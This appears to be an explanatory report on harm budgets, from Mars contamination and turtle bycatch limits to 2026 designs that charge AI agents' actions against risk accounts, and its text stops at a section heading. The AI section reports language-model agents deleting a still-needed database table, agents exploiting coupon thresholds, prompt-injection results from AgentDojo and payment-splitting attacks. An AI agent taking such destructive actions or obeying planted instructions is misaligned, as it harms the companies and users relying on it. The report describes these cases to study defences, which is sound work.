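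The value of P_g would have strongly affected whether a mission needed sterilisation. Suppose a lander carries 300,000 bacterial spores, the limit for the Viking landers of the 1970s before sterilisation, and that P_S × P_I × P_R is one in a thousand. Without sterilisation, an average of 300 spores would reach the Martian environment alive. If P_g is 10⁻¹⁰, the probability of contamination is 3 × 10⁻⁸, far below the mission's share of the allowance, and sterilisation is unnecessary. If P_g is 1, so that every spore grows, even a Viking-style sterilisation that kills all but one spore in 10,000 leaves a 3% chance of contamination, 30 times the allowance for all 90 missions together.

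After the Viking landers sent back data from Mars, NASA asked the National Research Council for better values of P_g. In 1978, a committee proposed less than 10⁻¹⁰ for most of the surface, less than 10⁻⁸ for deeper soil outside the polar regions, and less than 10⁻⁷ for the ice caps. It gave these values "reluctantly", and only because the quarantine rules required a number. No Mars mission flew under those recommendations.

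Scientists couldn't be sure of N₀, the number of microbes on a spacecraft, either. NASA's standard test heats a sample to 80°C and counts the colonies that grow within three days. The National Research Council warned that laboratory cultures can miss as many as 99% of the microbes in a population. But that would make N₀ too low by up to a factor of 100, which is small compared with the uncertainty in P_g.

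In 1984, COSPAR replaced the overall budget with categories based on a mission's destination and type. Category III covers Mars flybys and orbiters, Category IV covers landers, and Category V covers any mission that returns to Earth. Agencies still calculate some probabilities, such as the chance that an orbiter will crash, but the time limits now restart with each mission.

The National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, part of a 1992 review, supported the change with a sample calculation. It combined the 1978 value of P_g with rough figures for survival and release to estimate a contamination risk of about 10⁻¹⁴ per microbe. At that risk, a lander could carry 100 billion microbes, or 100,000 on every square centimetre, and still meet the limit of 10⁻³. That calculation gives one lander the whole planet's budget, but if 90 missions shared the budget equally, the lander could still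 carry about 1,100 microbes per square centimetre.

The scientists used the calculation to argue that multiplying so many uncertain figures was futile. It also shows that the budget measured the wrong harm. They had concluded that microbes from Earth had almost no chance of growing on Mars, but that even dead ones could ruin an experiment to detect life. A budget based on growth does not count dead microbes, however accurately P_g is estimated.

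The scientists instead recommended cleaning all landers at least as well as the Viking landers were cleaned before sterilisation, and sterilising those that would look for living organisms. COSPAR adopted this approach, which gives engineers a standard they can check before launch. Landers that are not looking for life may carry up to 300,000 spores, but this limit applies to each mission separately, so 90 such landers could carry 27 million. The National Research Council also points out that anyone who accepts both a limit on contamination and a fixed standard of cleanliness is still implicitly assuming some value of P_g.

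### What kept the nuclear budget in use

The nuclear estimates may be several times too high or too low, but engineers have failure records for most of the equipment in their models. For Mars, there was almost no data on the factor that mattered most, and nobody could check whether earlier spacecraft had left anything growing there.

AI developers face both kinds of uncertainty. A company can measure how often its chatbot gives a wrong drug dose, much as a plant records generator failures. But it has no such record for estimating the chance that its model will help someone build a biological weapon, so a budget for that risk would have the same weakness as the one for Mars.

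Nuclear engineers also know many of the ways an accident could happen. When inspectors find one that the plant's model omits, such as a flood through a shared drain, the plant can add it and recalculate its deadlines. Scientists studying Mars, by contrast, did not know what range of environments the planet contained or which microbes might survive in them. The NRC's fixed rules also protect against failures nobody has thought of, because the 30-day backstop and the ban on calculated deadlines after a complete loss of function do not depend on the model being right.

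Plant owners had their own reason to support the nuclear budget, which lets them keep a reactor running during a repair that would otherwise force a shutdown. Weglian attributes fewer unplanned outages, shorter refuelling stops and higher electricity sales to the wider practice of assessing risk and doing maintenance while the reactor runs. EPRI argues in its draft guideline that flexible deadlines can also improve safety by avoiding unnecessary shutdowns and letting plants do the most important repairs first.

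That benefit also gives a plant a reason to underestimate its risk, so someone else has to check the figures. COSPAR set the limits for Mars, but national space agencies applied them to their own missions. American nuclear plants also do their own calculations, but the NRC can test them with its own risk models. For a site with one reactor, the NRC's procedure allows 65 to 115 hours a year to examine 10 to 20 samples of maintenance work. Inspectors look for easily missed errors, such as a value of F₀ that already includes time when equipment is out for routine maintenance. Including that time makes the added risk look smaller and the deadline longer.

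The NRC is now reducing its inspections. Its staff estimated that a set of changes would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the Commission approved the staff's proposed revisions in March 2026. The revisions eliminated five inspection procedures and moved their most important requirements into others. But in May the NRC also added a check on whether a plant's risk model matches the actual plant. In September, it dropped the recommended number of these checks and let inspectors decide when a closer look was necessary.

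## Budgets of counted harm and of exposure: sea turtles and pesticides

American regulators have also set harm budgets by counting encounters or estimating exposure, rather than by modelling rare accidents. Hawaii's swordfish fleet has had yearly limits on its encounters with sea turtles since 2004. It has reached a limit three times, and each time had to stop fishing for the rest of the year. In 2000, regulators concluded that children could be taking in too much of the insecticide chlorpyrifos, and its makers gave up nearly all household uses.

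### An observer on every boat

The fleet fishes with longlines, each carrying about 950 baited hooks. To catch swordfish, boats set the hooks less than 100 metres deep, where the gear sometimes hooks or entangles loggerhead and leatherback turtles. A court order to protect turtles led the government to close the fishery in 2001. When it reopened in April 2004, boats had to use rounded hooks instead of J-shaped ones, and fish instead of squid as bait. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NOAA Fisheries) limited the fleet's yearly encounters with each species and put an observer on every trip.

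Chan and Pan cite figures in *Spillover Effects of Environmental Regulation for Sea Turtle Protection* showing that encounter rates then fell by 90% for loggerheads and 83% for leatherbacks compared with 1994–2002. Less fishing cannot by itself explain a lower rate, so the new hooks and bait were probably the main cause. The limits guarded against years when total encounters were high despite the lower rate.

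Each encounter uses one unit of the budget, whether or not the turtle survives. NOAA Fisheries estimated in 2019 that 21 leatherback encounters would cause only about three deaths, but an observer can record an encounter on the spot, without judging whether a released turtle will die later.

Observers report each encounter by satellite phone, so the count is almost always up to date. NOAA Fisheries' *Sea Turtle Interactions in the Hawaiʻi Shallow-set Longline Fishery* lists four closures since the fishery reopened.

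| Date of closure | Reason | Loggerheads that year | Leatherbacks that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2006 | Loggerhead limit of 17 | 17 | 1 |
| 18 November 2011 | Leatherback limit of 16 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 May 2018 | Court order | 33 | 6 |
| 19 March 2019 | Loggerhead limit of 17 | 17 | 0 |

Each time the fleet reached a limit, the final count for the year equaled that limit. The chatbot company in the earlier example, whose reports took 60 days to arrive, went over its budget of 500 by 120.

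### The settlement and the 2019 closure

In 2012, NOAA Fisheries doubled the loggerhead limit from 17 to 34 and raised the leatherback limit from 16 to 26. Conservation groups sued over the scientific assessment behind the new limits, and in 2017 a federal appeals court found fault with the agency's analysis. Saving Seafood's *Hawaii Longline Swordfish Fishery Closed for Rest of Year* (2018) reports that the industry helped negotiate a settlement. Under the settlement and the resulting court order, the fishery closed for the rest of 2018, and the loggerhead limit went back to 17 while the agency prepared a new assessment.

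The settlement probably did little to shorten the 2018 season, because the fleet had already encountered 33 loggerheads, one short of the old limit. It mattered much more in 2019. The new assessment was months late, so the lower limit still applied, and the fleet reached it in 11 weeks.

Many boats never got to fish for swordfish that season, according to Environment Hawai‘i's *Swordfish Fishery Closes Early Again After Hitting Loggerhead Catch Limit* (2019). Crews who had flown in had to switch their gear to catch tuna. The boats that had caught swordfish all landed it at once, which made it hard to sell. Roger Dang, whose family owned more than 20 fishing vessels, said that mainland buyers had just agreed to replace some imports with Hawaiian swordfish and were now losing confidence in the supply.

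A higher limit would have delayed the closure but probably not prevented it. The fleet was encountering about 1.5 loggerheads a week. At that rate, even a limit of 37, the most that agency staff expected the fleet to encounter in a year, would have lasted only until June.

### A limit shared by the whole fleet

A shared limit gives each boat too little reason to avoid turtles. Suppose 20 boats share a limit of 17. A captain who leaves a good fishing ground to avoid turtles bears the whole loss, while the other 19 boats get most of the benefit of a longer season. Captains also have a reason to start early, before others use up the limit. Economists call this a race to fish. The 2019 closure shows what boats that start late can lose, but it doesn't show whether the other boats had rushed.

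A few trips can also use up most of the allowance. In 2018, 16% of trips accounted for 58% of the loggerhead encounters, according to NOAA Fisheries' rule in the Federal Register (2020). The rule added limits of five loggerheads and two leatherbacks per trip. A boat that reaches either limit must return to port and wait five days before fishing for swordfish again. Including travel, it loses at least seven to ten days. If it reaches a trip limit twice in a year, its swordfish season is over, and its limit for the whole of the following year is five loggerheads or two leatherbacks.

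Trip limits put more of the burden on the boat that encounters the turtles. In a simulation by NOAA Fisheries scientists, a limit of five per trip would have cut loggerhead encounters in 2018 by 30%, even if captains had done nothing more to avoid turtles. The agency had also proposed a yearly limit for each boat. Environment Hawai‘i's *Longliners Chafe at Draft Measures to Protect Endangered Sea Turtles* reports that the regional fishery council sided with the industry and rejected this proposal, arguing that it would discourage boats from joining the fishery.

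The 2020 rule removed the fleet-wide limit on loggerheads. Trip limits don't cap the fleet's total, because each trip starts with a new allowance. If ten boats each made three trips and encountered four loggerheads on every trip, the fleet would encounter 120 without any boat reaching its limit. If encounters exceed 36 in a year, the agency must reassess the fishery's effect on loggerheads, but it doesn't have to close the fishery. The agency expected an average of 15.6 encounters a year and a less than 5% chance of exceeding 36.

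The rule took effect when the old limit was close to stopping the fleet again. By 8 September 2020, boats had encountered 13 of the 17 loggerheads allowed. NOAA Fisheries waived the usual 30-day delay because it expected the fleet to pass 17 before the peak season in October. It had already proposed the change in February, so the expected closure only sped the rule up.

The agency also had a scientific reason. It had introduced the loggerhead limit when scientists expected the North Pacific population to decline. By 2020, they estimated that the population was about 340,000 and growing by 2.3% a year.

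Western Pacific leatherbacks were declining by about 6% a year, so the agency lowered their limit from 26 encounters to 16, about a quarter below the 21 it had judged the species could withstand. The fishery council's scientific advisers called the 25% reduction from 21 "aspirational, overly conservative" (Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council, 2019). Other critics argued instead that the government should not permit any extra harm to a species already heading for extinction.

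NOAA Fisheries replied with a model of the leatherback population with and without the fleet's catch. The two projections differed only after about 2060, and the population died out around 2110 with the fishery and 2115 without it. The agency considered this difference inconsequential, partly because the model assumed that boats would keep catching the same number of turtles as the species disappeared, whereas encounters would probably become rarer. But a fixed limit of 16 would allow the fleet to catch a larger share of the population as it shrank.

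The fleet has not reached the leatherback limit since the 2020 rule. NOAA Fisheries' *Hawaiʻi Shallow-set Longline Fishery Interactions with Leatherback Sea Turtles* reports between 3 and 11 encounters a year from 2021 to 2025, and 8 by 27 May 2026. The fleet had used half its 2026 budget in the first 40% of the year.

### Whether foreign boats caught more turtles

Americans still eat swordfish when Hawaii's fishery closes. If foreign boats replace the missing catch and hook more turtles per tonne of fish, a closure could increase the total harm. Rausser and colleagues estimated in 2009 that the 2001–2004 closure had led to 2,882 extra turtle encounters elsewhere. Suspending one AI model could similarly send users to a less safe one.

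Their estimate relied on American imports, which can rise either because foreign boats catch more swordfish or because they sell more of their catch to the United States. Chan and Pan therefore compared catches in the North and Central Pacific. They estimated the trend in foreign catches from 1991 to 2000, extended it to 2012, and compared the foreign catch's departures from that trend with the American catch. Each one-tonne drop in the American catch was associated with a rise of about one tonne in the foreign catch.

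They then estimated how many turtles the region's swordfish fleets encountered.

| Scenario | Turtle encounters a year |
|---|---|
| Estimate for 2012 | 2,270 |
| Hawaii's fleet returns to its historical peak and displaces an equal foreign catch | 2,010 |
| Every fleet has Hawaii's encounter rate | 392 |

Better fishing methods abroad would therefore prevent about seven times as many encounters as expanding Hawaii's fleet.

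On Chan and Pan's figures, foreign boats encounter about six times as many turtles per tonne of swordfish as Hawaii's boats do, so a closure would increase total encounters if foreign boats replaced more than about a sixth of Hawaii's catch. But the foreign encounter rates come from a few studies, and some fleets had no data. The estimates also combine all turtle species, so they don't show how a closure affects leatherbacks.

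Scorse, Richards and King (2017), in *The Market Transfer Effect in the Hawaiian Longline Fishery*, argue that the foreign catch would have grown anyway. Spain's fleet expanded with about $2.4 billion in subsidies between 2000 and 2006, while mad cow disease led Europeans to eat more fish. Spain's catch in the eastern Pacific rose further after Hawaii's fishery reopened, from an average of 4,802 tonnes a year in 2001–2004 to 8,204 in 2005–2013. This is a good objection to the 2009 estimate but a weaker one to Chan and Pan's, because Spanish boats fished in the south-eastern Pacific, outside the area Chan and Pan studied.

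Within that area, Scorse and colleagues found that only Taiwan and the Philippines increased their catches during the closure. They attribute most of Taiwan's increase to its growing tuna fleet, which catches some swordfish by accident. Filipino fishers mainly worked close to shore with single-hook hand lines, which rarely catch turtles. If those explanations are right, the closure may have caused little or no extra harm.

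Scorse and colleagues also point out that foreign catches kept rising after 2004, although they should have fallen if Hawaii's closure had caused the earlier increase. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Hawaii's swordfish catch in 2005–2008 was still only half its level before the closure, and growth in foreign catches slowed from 10% a year to 1%.

Displacement is plausible, but the one-for-one estimate comes from data covering 22 years, during which many other things changed. Both sides had links to parties in the dispute. NOAA funded Chan and Pan's study, and Pan worked for NOAA Fisheries. Earthjustice, which took part in the lawsuit over the turtle limits, funded an earlier version of the critique. In 2020, NOAA Fisheries itself declined to count turtles caught by foreign boats as an effect of its decisions, because it did not find the evidence strong enough.

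### One allowance for all exposures

The turtle limits cap a fleet's encounters, while the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 limits each person's exposure to a pesticide. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a maximum residue, called a tolerance, for each pesticide on each food. Under the act, it must be reasonably certain that a person's total exposure to the chemical will do no harm. EPA's *General Principles for Performing Aggregate Exposure and Risk Assessments for Pesticides* explains that this total includes exposure from food, drinking water and use around the home, whether people swallow the pesticide, breathe it in or absorb it through the skin.

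Regulators and pesticide makers call this shared allowance the "risk cup". Each use of the chemical adds to the cup, and when it is full, EPA cannot approve another use unless exposure from existing ones falls.

Suppose animals show no ill effects from a pesticide at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day. Regulators commonly divide this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. That leaves 0.01 milligrams. The act adds a further safety factor for children, normally 10, although EPA may choose a lower one if it has reliable evidence that children would still be safe.

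| Child's daily exposure (mg per kg) | Share of allowance with a factor of 3 | Share of allowance with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Food and water: 0.0008 | 24% | 80% |
| Home use: 0.0012 | 36% | 120% |
| Total: 0.0020 | 60% | 200% |

Raising the children's safety factor from 3 to 10 cuts the allowance by 70%, although nobody's exposure has changed. If the maker gives up the pesticide's home use, the remaining exposure falls within the allowance again.

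Like the per-person limits discussed earlier, the risk cup does not cap how many people are exposed.

### How chlorpyrifos exceeded its allowance

Chlorpyrifos blocks an enzyme that nerves need to work. Moderate exposure can cause headaches, nausea and muscle twitching, and high exposure can paralyse breathing and kill. By 2000, it was the most widely used pesticide in and around American homes, and farmers used it on more than 40 crops. *An Agreement Between EPA and Pesticide Manufacturers* (Bueschen, 2001) gives an EPA lawyer's account of what happened next.

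In October 1999, EPA published a draft assessment with a children's safety factor of 3. Under this draft, exposure through food was acceptable, but exposure from household use was above the agency's level of concern. After new data showed that newborn rats were more sensitive than adults to low doses, EPA raised the factor to 10. With the higher factor, short-term exposure through food alone was also too high, mainly because of fresh apples, tomatoes and grapes.

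The law limited total exposure but did not specify which uses had to end. EPA's lawyers began drafting a notice to cancel the risky uses, while its officials talked with Dow, the company that had produced most of the safety data. After several weeks, Dow proposed a plan. EPA accepted it as a starting point and brought in the other makers of the basic ingredient. EPA and the companies began negotiating on 31 May 2000 and signed an agreement on 7 June, the day before EPA was due to present its findings to the public.

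The makers of chlorpyrifos agreed to give up nearly all household uses, except ant and roach baits in child-resistant packaging. They also agreed to end its use on tomatoes and on apple trees after blossom, and to phase out termite treatments. Golf courses could keep using it at no more than one pound per acre, a rate that took up less of the allowance. EPA had found that four pounds per acre would expose children to too much but one pound would not.

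EPA decided how far exposure had to fall, but the makers of chlorpyrifos had a large say in how to reduce it. More than 100 companies sold products containing it, and most took no part in the talks. The agreement applied to them through new conditions on the labels of the ingredient they bought. Farmers and families had been able to comment on the draft assessment but were not parties to the agreement.

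A company protecting its profits would first drop the uses that earn the least profit per unit of exposure. This is the shadow-price rule from the knapsack problem, with exposure as the scarce resource. Household treatments would be an obvious use to drop, because they expose children directly. But profit per unit of exposure can be a poor measure of public benefit, so EPA still had reason to check which uses the makers wanted to keep.

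The agreement also took effect much more slowly than a fishery closure. Manufacturers had to stop producing most household products by December 2000, but shops could sell existing stock until the end of 2001. Some environmental and health advocates criticised EPA for not removing the products from shelves at once.

Chlorpyrifos is one of the organophosphates, a group of insecticides that act on the same enzyme. A person could be within the limit for each one and still be harmed by their combined effect. The act requires EPA to consider them together, but in 2000 the agency was still working out how to do so. Bueschen expected the combined assessment to lead to further restrictions.

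### The dispute over the remaining crops

In 2007, two environmental groups petitioned EPA to ban chlorpyrifos on food. The dispute lasted until April 2021, when a federal appeals court gave the agency 60 days to issue a final rule (EPA, 2023). In August 2021, EPA revoked every chlorpyrifos tolerance, which effectively ended its use on food and animal feed.

Growers and one manufacturer challenged the rule. EPA's 2020 proposal had identified 11 "high-benefit" crop uses that might remain. EPA (2022) recorded objections from soybean, sugar beet and cherry growers who wanted to keep their uses. In November 2023, another appeals court overturned the ban, ruling that EPA should have considered keeping some uses. The old tolerances came back into force.

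In December 2024, EPA proposed to revoke all tolerances except those for the 11 crops, which also include apples, citrus, cotton and wheat. According to EPA, those crops accounted for about 55% of the chlorpyrifos used in American farming between 2014 and 2018. Agriculture Dive called the proposal "somewhat symbolic" because manufacturers had already agreed, beginning in 2022, to stop making the chemical for other crops. EPA (2025) reopened the proposal for public comment and planned an interim decision on chlorpyrifos for 2026.

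Lawsuits over harm from earlier use continue. *Chlorpyrifos Parkinson's Lawsuit Puts Pesticide Exposure Back in Spotlight* (Martin, 2026) reports on a Californian with early-onset Parkinson's disease who alleges that commercial nurseries beside his home exposed him to chlorpyrifos from about 2003 to 2020, after the household ban. No court has ruled on the claim. An illness that appears years after exposure, unlike a turtle caught on a hook, cannot be counted in time to stop the exposure.

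## Running accounts of the risk taken by AI agents

An AI agent can place an order, delete a database or email a private file within seconds, so a budget that counts harm only after it happens may run out before anyone notices. Several designs from 2026 charge each action to the budget before it takes effect, and block the action if too little of the budget remains. *The Irreversibility Budget*, from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, is the most complete of these designs and deals with companies that run many agents at once.

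Its running example is a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent buys for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company will tolerate $250,000 of losses in a trading day. Then a supplier's price starts to rise, and all 50 agents decide to buy immediately. Every order passes its own check, but together they could total $2.5 million.

### Pricing what the company cannot recover

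The charge for an action is the loss that remains after the company has done what it can to undo it, for example through refunds or cancellations. A signed long-term contract may leave a large loss, whereas a draft order can be cancelled with almost none. Nobody knows in advance how much the company will recover, so the charge is set at a confidence level. At 95%, the remaining loss will be no more than the charge in 95 cases out of 100.

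In the researchers' simulation, the company loses 25% of an order's value on average, but more than 52% in the worst 5% of cases. The charge for a $15,000 order is therefore $7,800, although the average loss is $3,750.

A 95% charge does not reflect how bad the worst 5% of cases are. An action with a 4% chance of losing $1 million, and no other risk, would have a charge of zero, although its expected loss is $40,000. The researchers note that their design could instead use expected shortfall, which averages the losses in the worst cases. For this action, the average over the worst 5% is $800,000.

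The agent never decides how much of the harm budget its actions use, because an attacker could trick it into describing a non-refundable payment as refundable. Separate software classifies each action by the tool the agent is using and the system the request will reach. If the software doesn't recognise an action, it deducts the largest amount set for any class that might apply.

### Reserve, confirm, cancel

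Each agent has an account, and so do its workflow (the group of agents working on the same job) and the whole organisation. An action has to fit within all three accounts.

1. Before the action, the software calculates the charge and adds it to each account's past charges and to any amounts it has reserved for actions in progress.
2. If the total fits within all three budgets, the software reserves the charge in all three accounts at once. If not, it blocks the action or refers it to a person.
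3. When the action takes effect, the software confirms the charge.
4. If the agent abandons the action, or the company manages to reverse it, the software cancels the charge and restores that part of the budget.

Reserving each order's charge before the order goes through prevents two agents from using the same part of the budget. Suppose the organisation has $10,000 left when two agents each propose a $15,000 order, and each order carries a charge of $7,800. The software reserves $7,800 for the first order, which leaves too little for the second. If it deducted charges only after orders went through, both could pass and the account would be $5,600 over budget.

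Sometimes the software can't determine whether an action took effect, for instance because the connection failed after the agent sent an order. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that makes similar reservations for computing resources, counts the maximum as used in such cases unless it has a better measurement.

A person may approve an action that does not fit the budget. The software then charges it to a separate, recorded allowance and leaves the original budget unchanged. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser approach, in which software interrupts an agent that makes unusually many tool calls, prompts it to reconsider, and then raises the limit by half. A limit of 20 calls would become 30 and then 45, so the limit works more like a repeated warning than a budget.

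### Fifty agents and $250,000

In the simulation, the 50 agents place orders at random over 1,000 time steps. Ordinary demand uses about 85% of the budget. For 50 of the 1,000 steps, a price alert makes every agent 100 times as likely to buy. The researchers ran the simulation 300 times for each set of rules.

| Number of agents | Average loss with checks on single orders | Average loss with the budget |
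|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

With 50 agents and checks on single orders, losses exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs. With the budget, they never did.

The company loses an average of only 48% of what it would tolerate because each order is charged to the budget at more than its average loss. The charge is 52% of the order's value, so a $250,000 budget allows about $480,000 of orders. The average loss is 25% of that, or $120,000.

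The budget also limited an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into many small payments. Checks on single payments let the whole amount through. The budget let through $459,000, however small the payments were, because the charge against the budget depends on the value of the payments rather than their number.

Stopping the agents only after losses appeared worked less well. A rule that halted all purchases once observed losses reached $250,000 ended with losses at 1.03 times the tolerance when the company saw them instantly and 2.2 times when it saw them 50 steps late. The purchasing agents, unlike Hawaii's swordfish fleet, could do most of the damage before the first report arrived.

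### The cost in blocked work

With a budget equal to the tolerance, all routine orders placed before the price alert went through, but only 14% of orders placed during it did. The budget was then spent, and the software blocked even routine orders until the next window. A smaller budget of $125,000 still let 93% of routine orders through.

Doubling the budget to $500,000 let more of the burst through, but losses then exceeded the $250,000 tolerance in 33% of runs. The researchers had more success with two other changes:

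- When one workflow misbehaved and used up the shared budget, an innocent workflow could complete only 48% of its work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the budget raised this to 89%.
- Letting a person approve up to 50 extra actions per window allowed 93% of the work after the burst to go ahead. The company took on another $75,000 of risk, which the software recorded separately.

Renewing the budget for each window created a different problem, because an attacker who spread a campaign over three windows got 72% of it through.

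These costs may be somewhat overstated, because the simulation never returned any of the budget after a refund. It also did not test the full cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling.

### When the charges are wrong

The budget worked in the simulation because the researchers knew the correct charges. When they halved every charge, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Doubling the budget had almost the same result, since both changes let through twice as many orders. The halved charge was 26% of an order's value, barely more than the average loss of 25%. Using the whole budget led to an average loss of about $240,000, and bad luck often pushed the total over $250,000.

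Charging too much is safer but can make the agents useless. When the researchers quadrupled the charges, only 5% of the proposed value went through. Managers would at least notice that problem, but if the charges are too low, the account shows no problem while the company loses too much.

Misclassified actions did more damage. When attackers managed to pass off final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs.

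The researchers also tested a price alert that made losses harder to recover, as might happen if many buyers tried to cancel at once. Average recovery fell from 75% to 25%, so an order lost 75% of its value on average, but the software still charged only 52% of that value to the account. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs while the account showed the company within budget. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the software reacted almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than not reacting.

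To find out whether agents act alike, the researchers analysed 38,452 records from two public tests of AI agents. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, agents given the same task took the same external actions, such as refunds or deletions, far more often than they would by chance. In AgentDojo, attackers plant malicious instructions in material that agents read. On average, a single planted instruction led to the same external action in 84% of the runs in which agents encountered it, even though their tasks differed.

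This is good evidence that a shared trigger can make many agents do the same thing. It is weaker evidence for the 59% result, because the records don't show how much money anyone lost or could have recovered. There are still theoretical reasons to expect shared losses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), shows that agents built on the same model share a risk that does not shrink as a company adds more of them. It recommends limiting dependence on any single model.

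### A short proof, and a budget that made things worse

Three other designs from 2026 offer different protection, and each depends on its own assumption about the charges. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides, for each action, whether to let the agent act directly, run an automatic check, try the action in a safe copy of the system, or ask a person. An optional account limits the expected harm from actions the agent takes directly, and the proof of this limit is short.

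1. For each direct action, the software charges at least the expected harm, given everything it knows at the time.
2. It never allows a direct action that would take the total charge above the budget.
3. The expected total harm is the sum of the expected harms of the separate actions, even if the actions affect one another.
4. The expected total harm is therefore no greater than the expected total charge, which is no greater than the budget.

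The first step is hard to achieve. In a simulation with 2.4 million test actions, the true expected harm was higher than the charge for 54% of direct actions. Zhang and colleagues had calibrated the estimates to be about right on average, but such estimates will often be too low for a particular action. Many of these errors cancelled out, so harm from direct actions exceeded the budget by only 2% to 10%. The account also left out harm from actions that went wrong despite a check, which was about half of the total harm.

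Surprisingly, adding the account while keeping the amount of computing the same raised the share of runs with a seriously harmful action from 7.02% to 11.82%. Once the budget ran out, the software started checking low-risk actions late in each run, which left less computing for checking more dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave the account out of their standard design.

That result counts against using a budget to decide which actions to check. It is weaker evidence against a budget that blocks actions, like the one for the purchasing agents. The version with the account also needed only half as many human approvals, and the simulation assumed how well each kind of check works. Still, a company that checks every action once its budget is used up could end up checking the wrong ones.

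### Reserves for each action

Even if the expected total harm is within the budget, some runs can go far over it. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) borrows from insurance to aim for a stronger guarantee, on actual losses. The software calculates a reserve for each action, equal to the extra loss the action might cause compared with a safe alternative, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out, plus a margin for error. If the reserve fits within the budget, the software deducts it and issues a permit, which is valid only if nothing relevant has changed by the time the agent acts.

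Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and each has at most a 0.05% chance of causing a loss larger than the reserve set aside for that action. The chance that any loss exceeds its reserve is then at most 5%, so with at least 95% probability, total losses never exceed total reserves.

This guarantee assumes that every reserve is large enough 99.95% of the time in the situation the agent faces. Chen has not yet tested this assumption on new data. Another drawback of the guarantee is that the software does not return unused reserves, so an agent can run out of budget after causing little or no loss.

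Chen's experiments show that a budget's effect depends heavily on its size. In one, three language models had the task of removing a database table that looked unused but was still needed. Deleting it was the worst action available, causing a loss of $1,350 and requiring a reserve of about 6,400 units. A budget of 500 units prevented the deletion every time. A budget of 6,500 units allowed it, as designed, and two of the models deleted the table in all five of their runs, while the third did so in two of five.

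Agents can also exploit gaps in the rules for setting reserves. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, but ten $50 coupons needed none, because each was below the threshold for small payments. Chen closed this gap by adding up related payments to the same customer before setting the reserve.

### Budgeting for the worst outcomes

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) presents a design for handling actions that are usually harmless but occasionally disastrous, such as one with a 4% chance of losing $1 million. The agent starts each task with a budget of 20 points. Before each step, the software generates 200 possible results and gives each a risk score. It then averages roughly the worst 5%, with slightly more weight on the highest scores. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, the software rejects the step and tries another. After three failed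 attempts, it gives a safe reply and ends the task. If the step goes ahead, the software deducts its score from the budget.

Attacks that put malicious instructions in the user's request succeeded against Llama3-70B 88% of the time with no defence and 44% with this one. With an ordinary average in place of the average of the worst results, they succeeded 70% of the time. The results for GPT-4o are harder to interpret, because part of the system apparently made that model easier to attack. Attacks succeeded 56% of the time with no defence, 40% with the full design and 72% with the ordinary average.

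Pan and colleagues do not prove a limit on real harm. Their method assumes that the 200 sampled results include the dangerous ones, but a sample of that size would miss a one-in-10,000 outcome 98% of the time. It also assumes that the scores reflect how bad each outcome would be. The scores come partly from another language model and partly from rules that look for personal data and for words such as "delete" or "payment". The scores have no unit, so nobody can say how many dollars or injuries a budget of 20 allows.

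### From lost money to injuries and misuse

All these accounts can keep total charges within a budget, but they limit harm only if the charges are accurate. For financial losses, a company can check the charges against invoices and refunds, then correct them. The purchasing results are therefore a reasonable guide to similar work, such as issuing refunds or managing cloud services, where mistakes have a known price and the company can reverse many of them.

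The charge for a leak of private data is harder to set. Nobody can recover the data, so the charge should include all of the expected harm, and there is no receipt to show whether it was right. *The Irreversibility Budget* allows separate accounts for money, data loss and other harms that have no common unit, but the researchers did not test this. In one test in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), software with an overall limit of 10% let through violations in only 2.9% of the fields in agents' tool calls, but these included every field that attackers had targeted. Separate limits for each kind of field stopped all the attacks.

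Another option is to count harmful events without pricing them. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, record whether an agent has caused any of five kinds of harm, including privacy leaks and security breaches. A harm stays on the record even if someone later repairs the damage. The software gives each proposed action a risk score and stops the agent when a score is too high. To set the cut-off, the researchers replay n past tasks and choose the loosest one for which

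(1 + number of tasks with harm) ÷ (1 + n)

is no higher than the chosen limit. With 492 past tasks and a limit of 10%, at most 48 may include harm.

The guarantee holds only on average and assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, so a particular batch can exceed the limit. It also limits only the rate of harm, not the total. For rare, serious harms, the main obstacle is the amount of data required. With 492 past tasks, the formula cannot support any limit below 1 in 493. A limit of one in a million would require about a million recorded tasks.

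The evidence on physical injury is even thinner. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposed an irreversibility budget for military agents some months before the Max Planck design. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1, and the agent must stop and ask for new authorisation when its total reaches a limit set by the commander. In the paper's example, eight surveillance drones are allowed 5 points each but only 25 as a group, so they cannot all use their full allowance. The paper reports no experiment, and the scores measure how irreversible an action is rather than how many people it might hurt.

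These designs handle misuse least well, because they control a tool, such as a payment system, at the moment the agent uses it. If a chatbot helps someone plan an attack, the harmful act happens later and outside the software's control. The software would have to deduct from the harm budget when the chatbot answers, based on the probability that this user will carry out the attack and that the answer will make a difference. Such an estimate would have the same weakness as the estimates behind the Mars budget.

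## What would count against a budget for frontier AI

The purchasing agents in the Max Planck simulation placed orders with a known price, whereas a frontier model answers questions about drug doses, talks to people in crisis and writes code that strangers will run. To use a harm budget for such a model, a company would have to decide which events count against the budget and how much to deduct for each. Depending on those choices, the same year of operation could use up none of the budget or all of it.

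### Counting harm or estimating it

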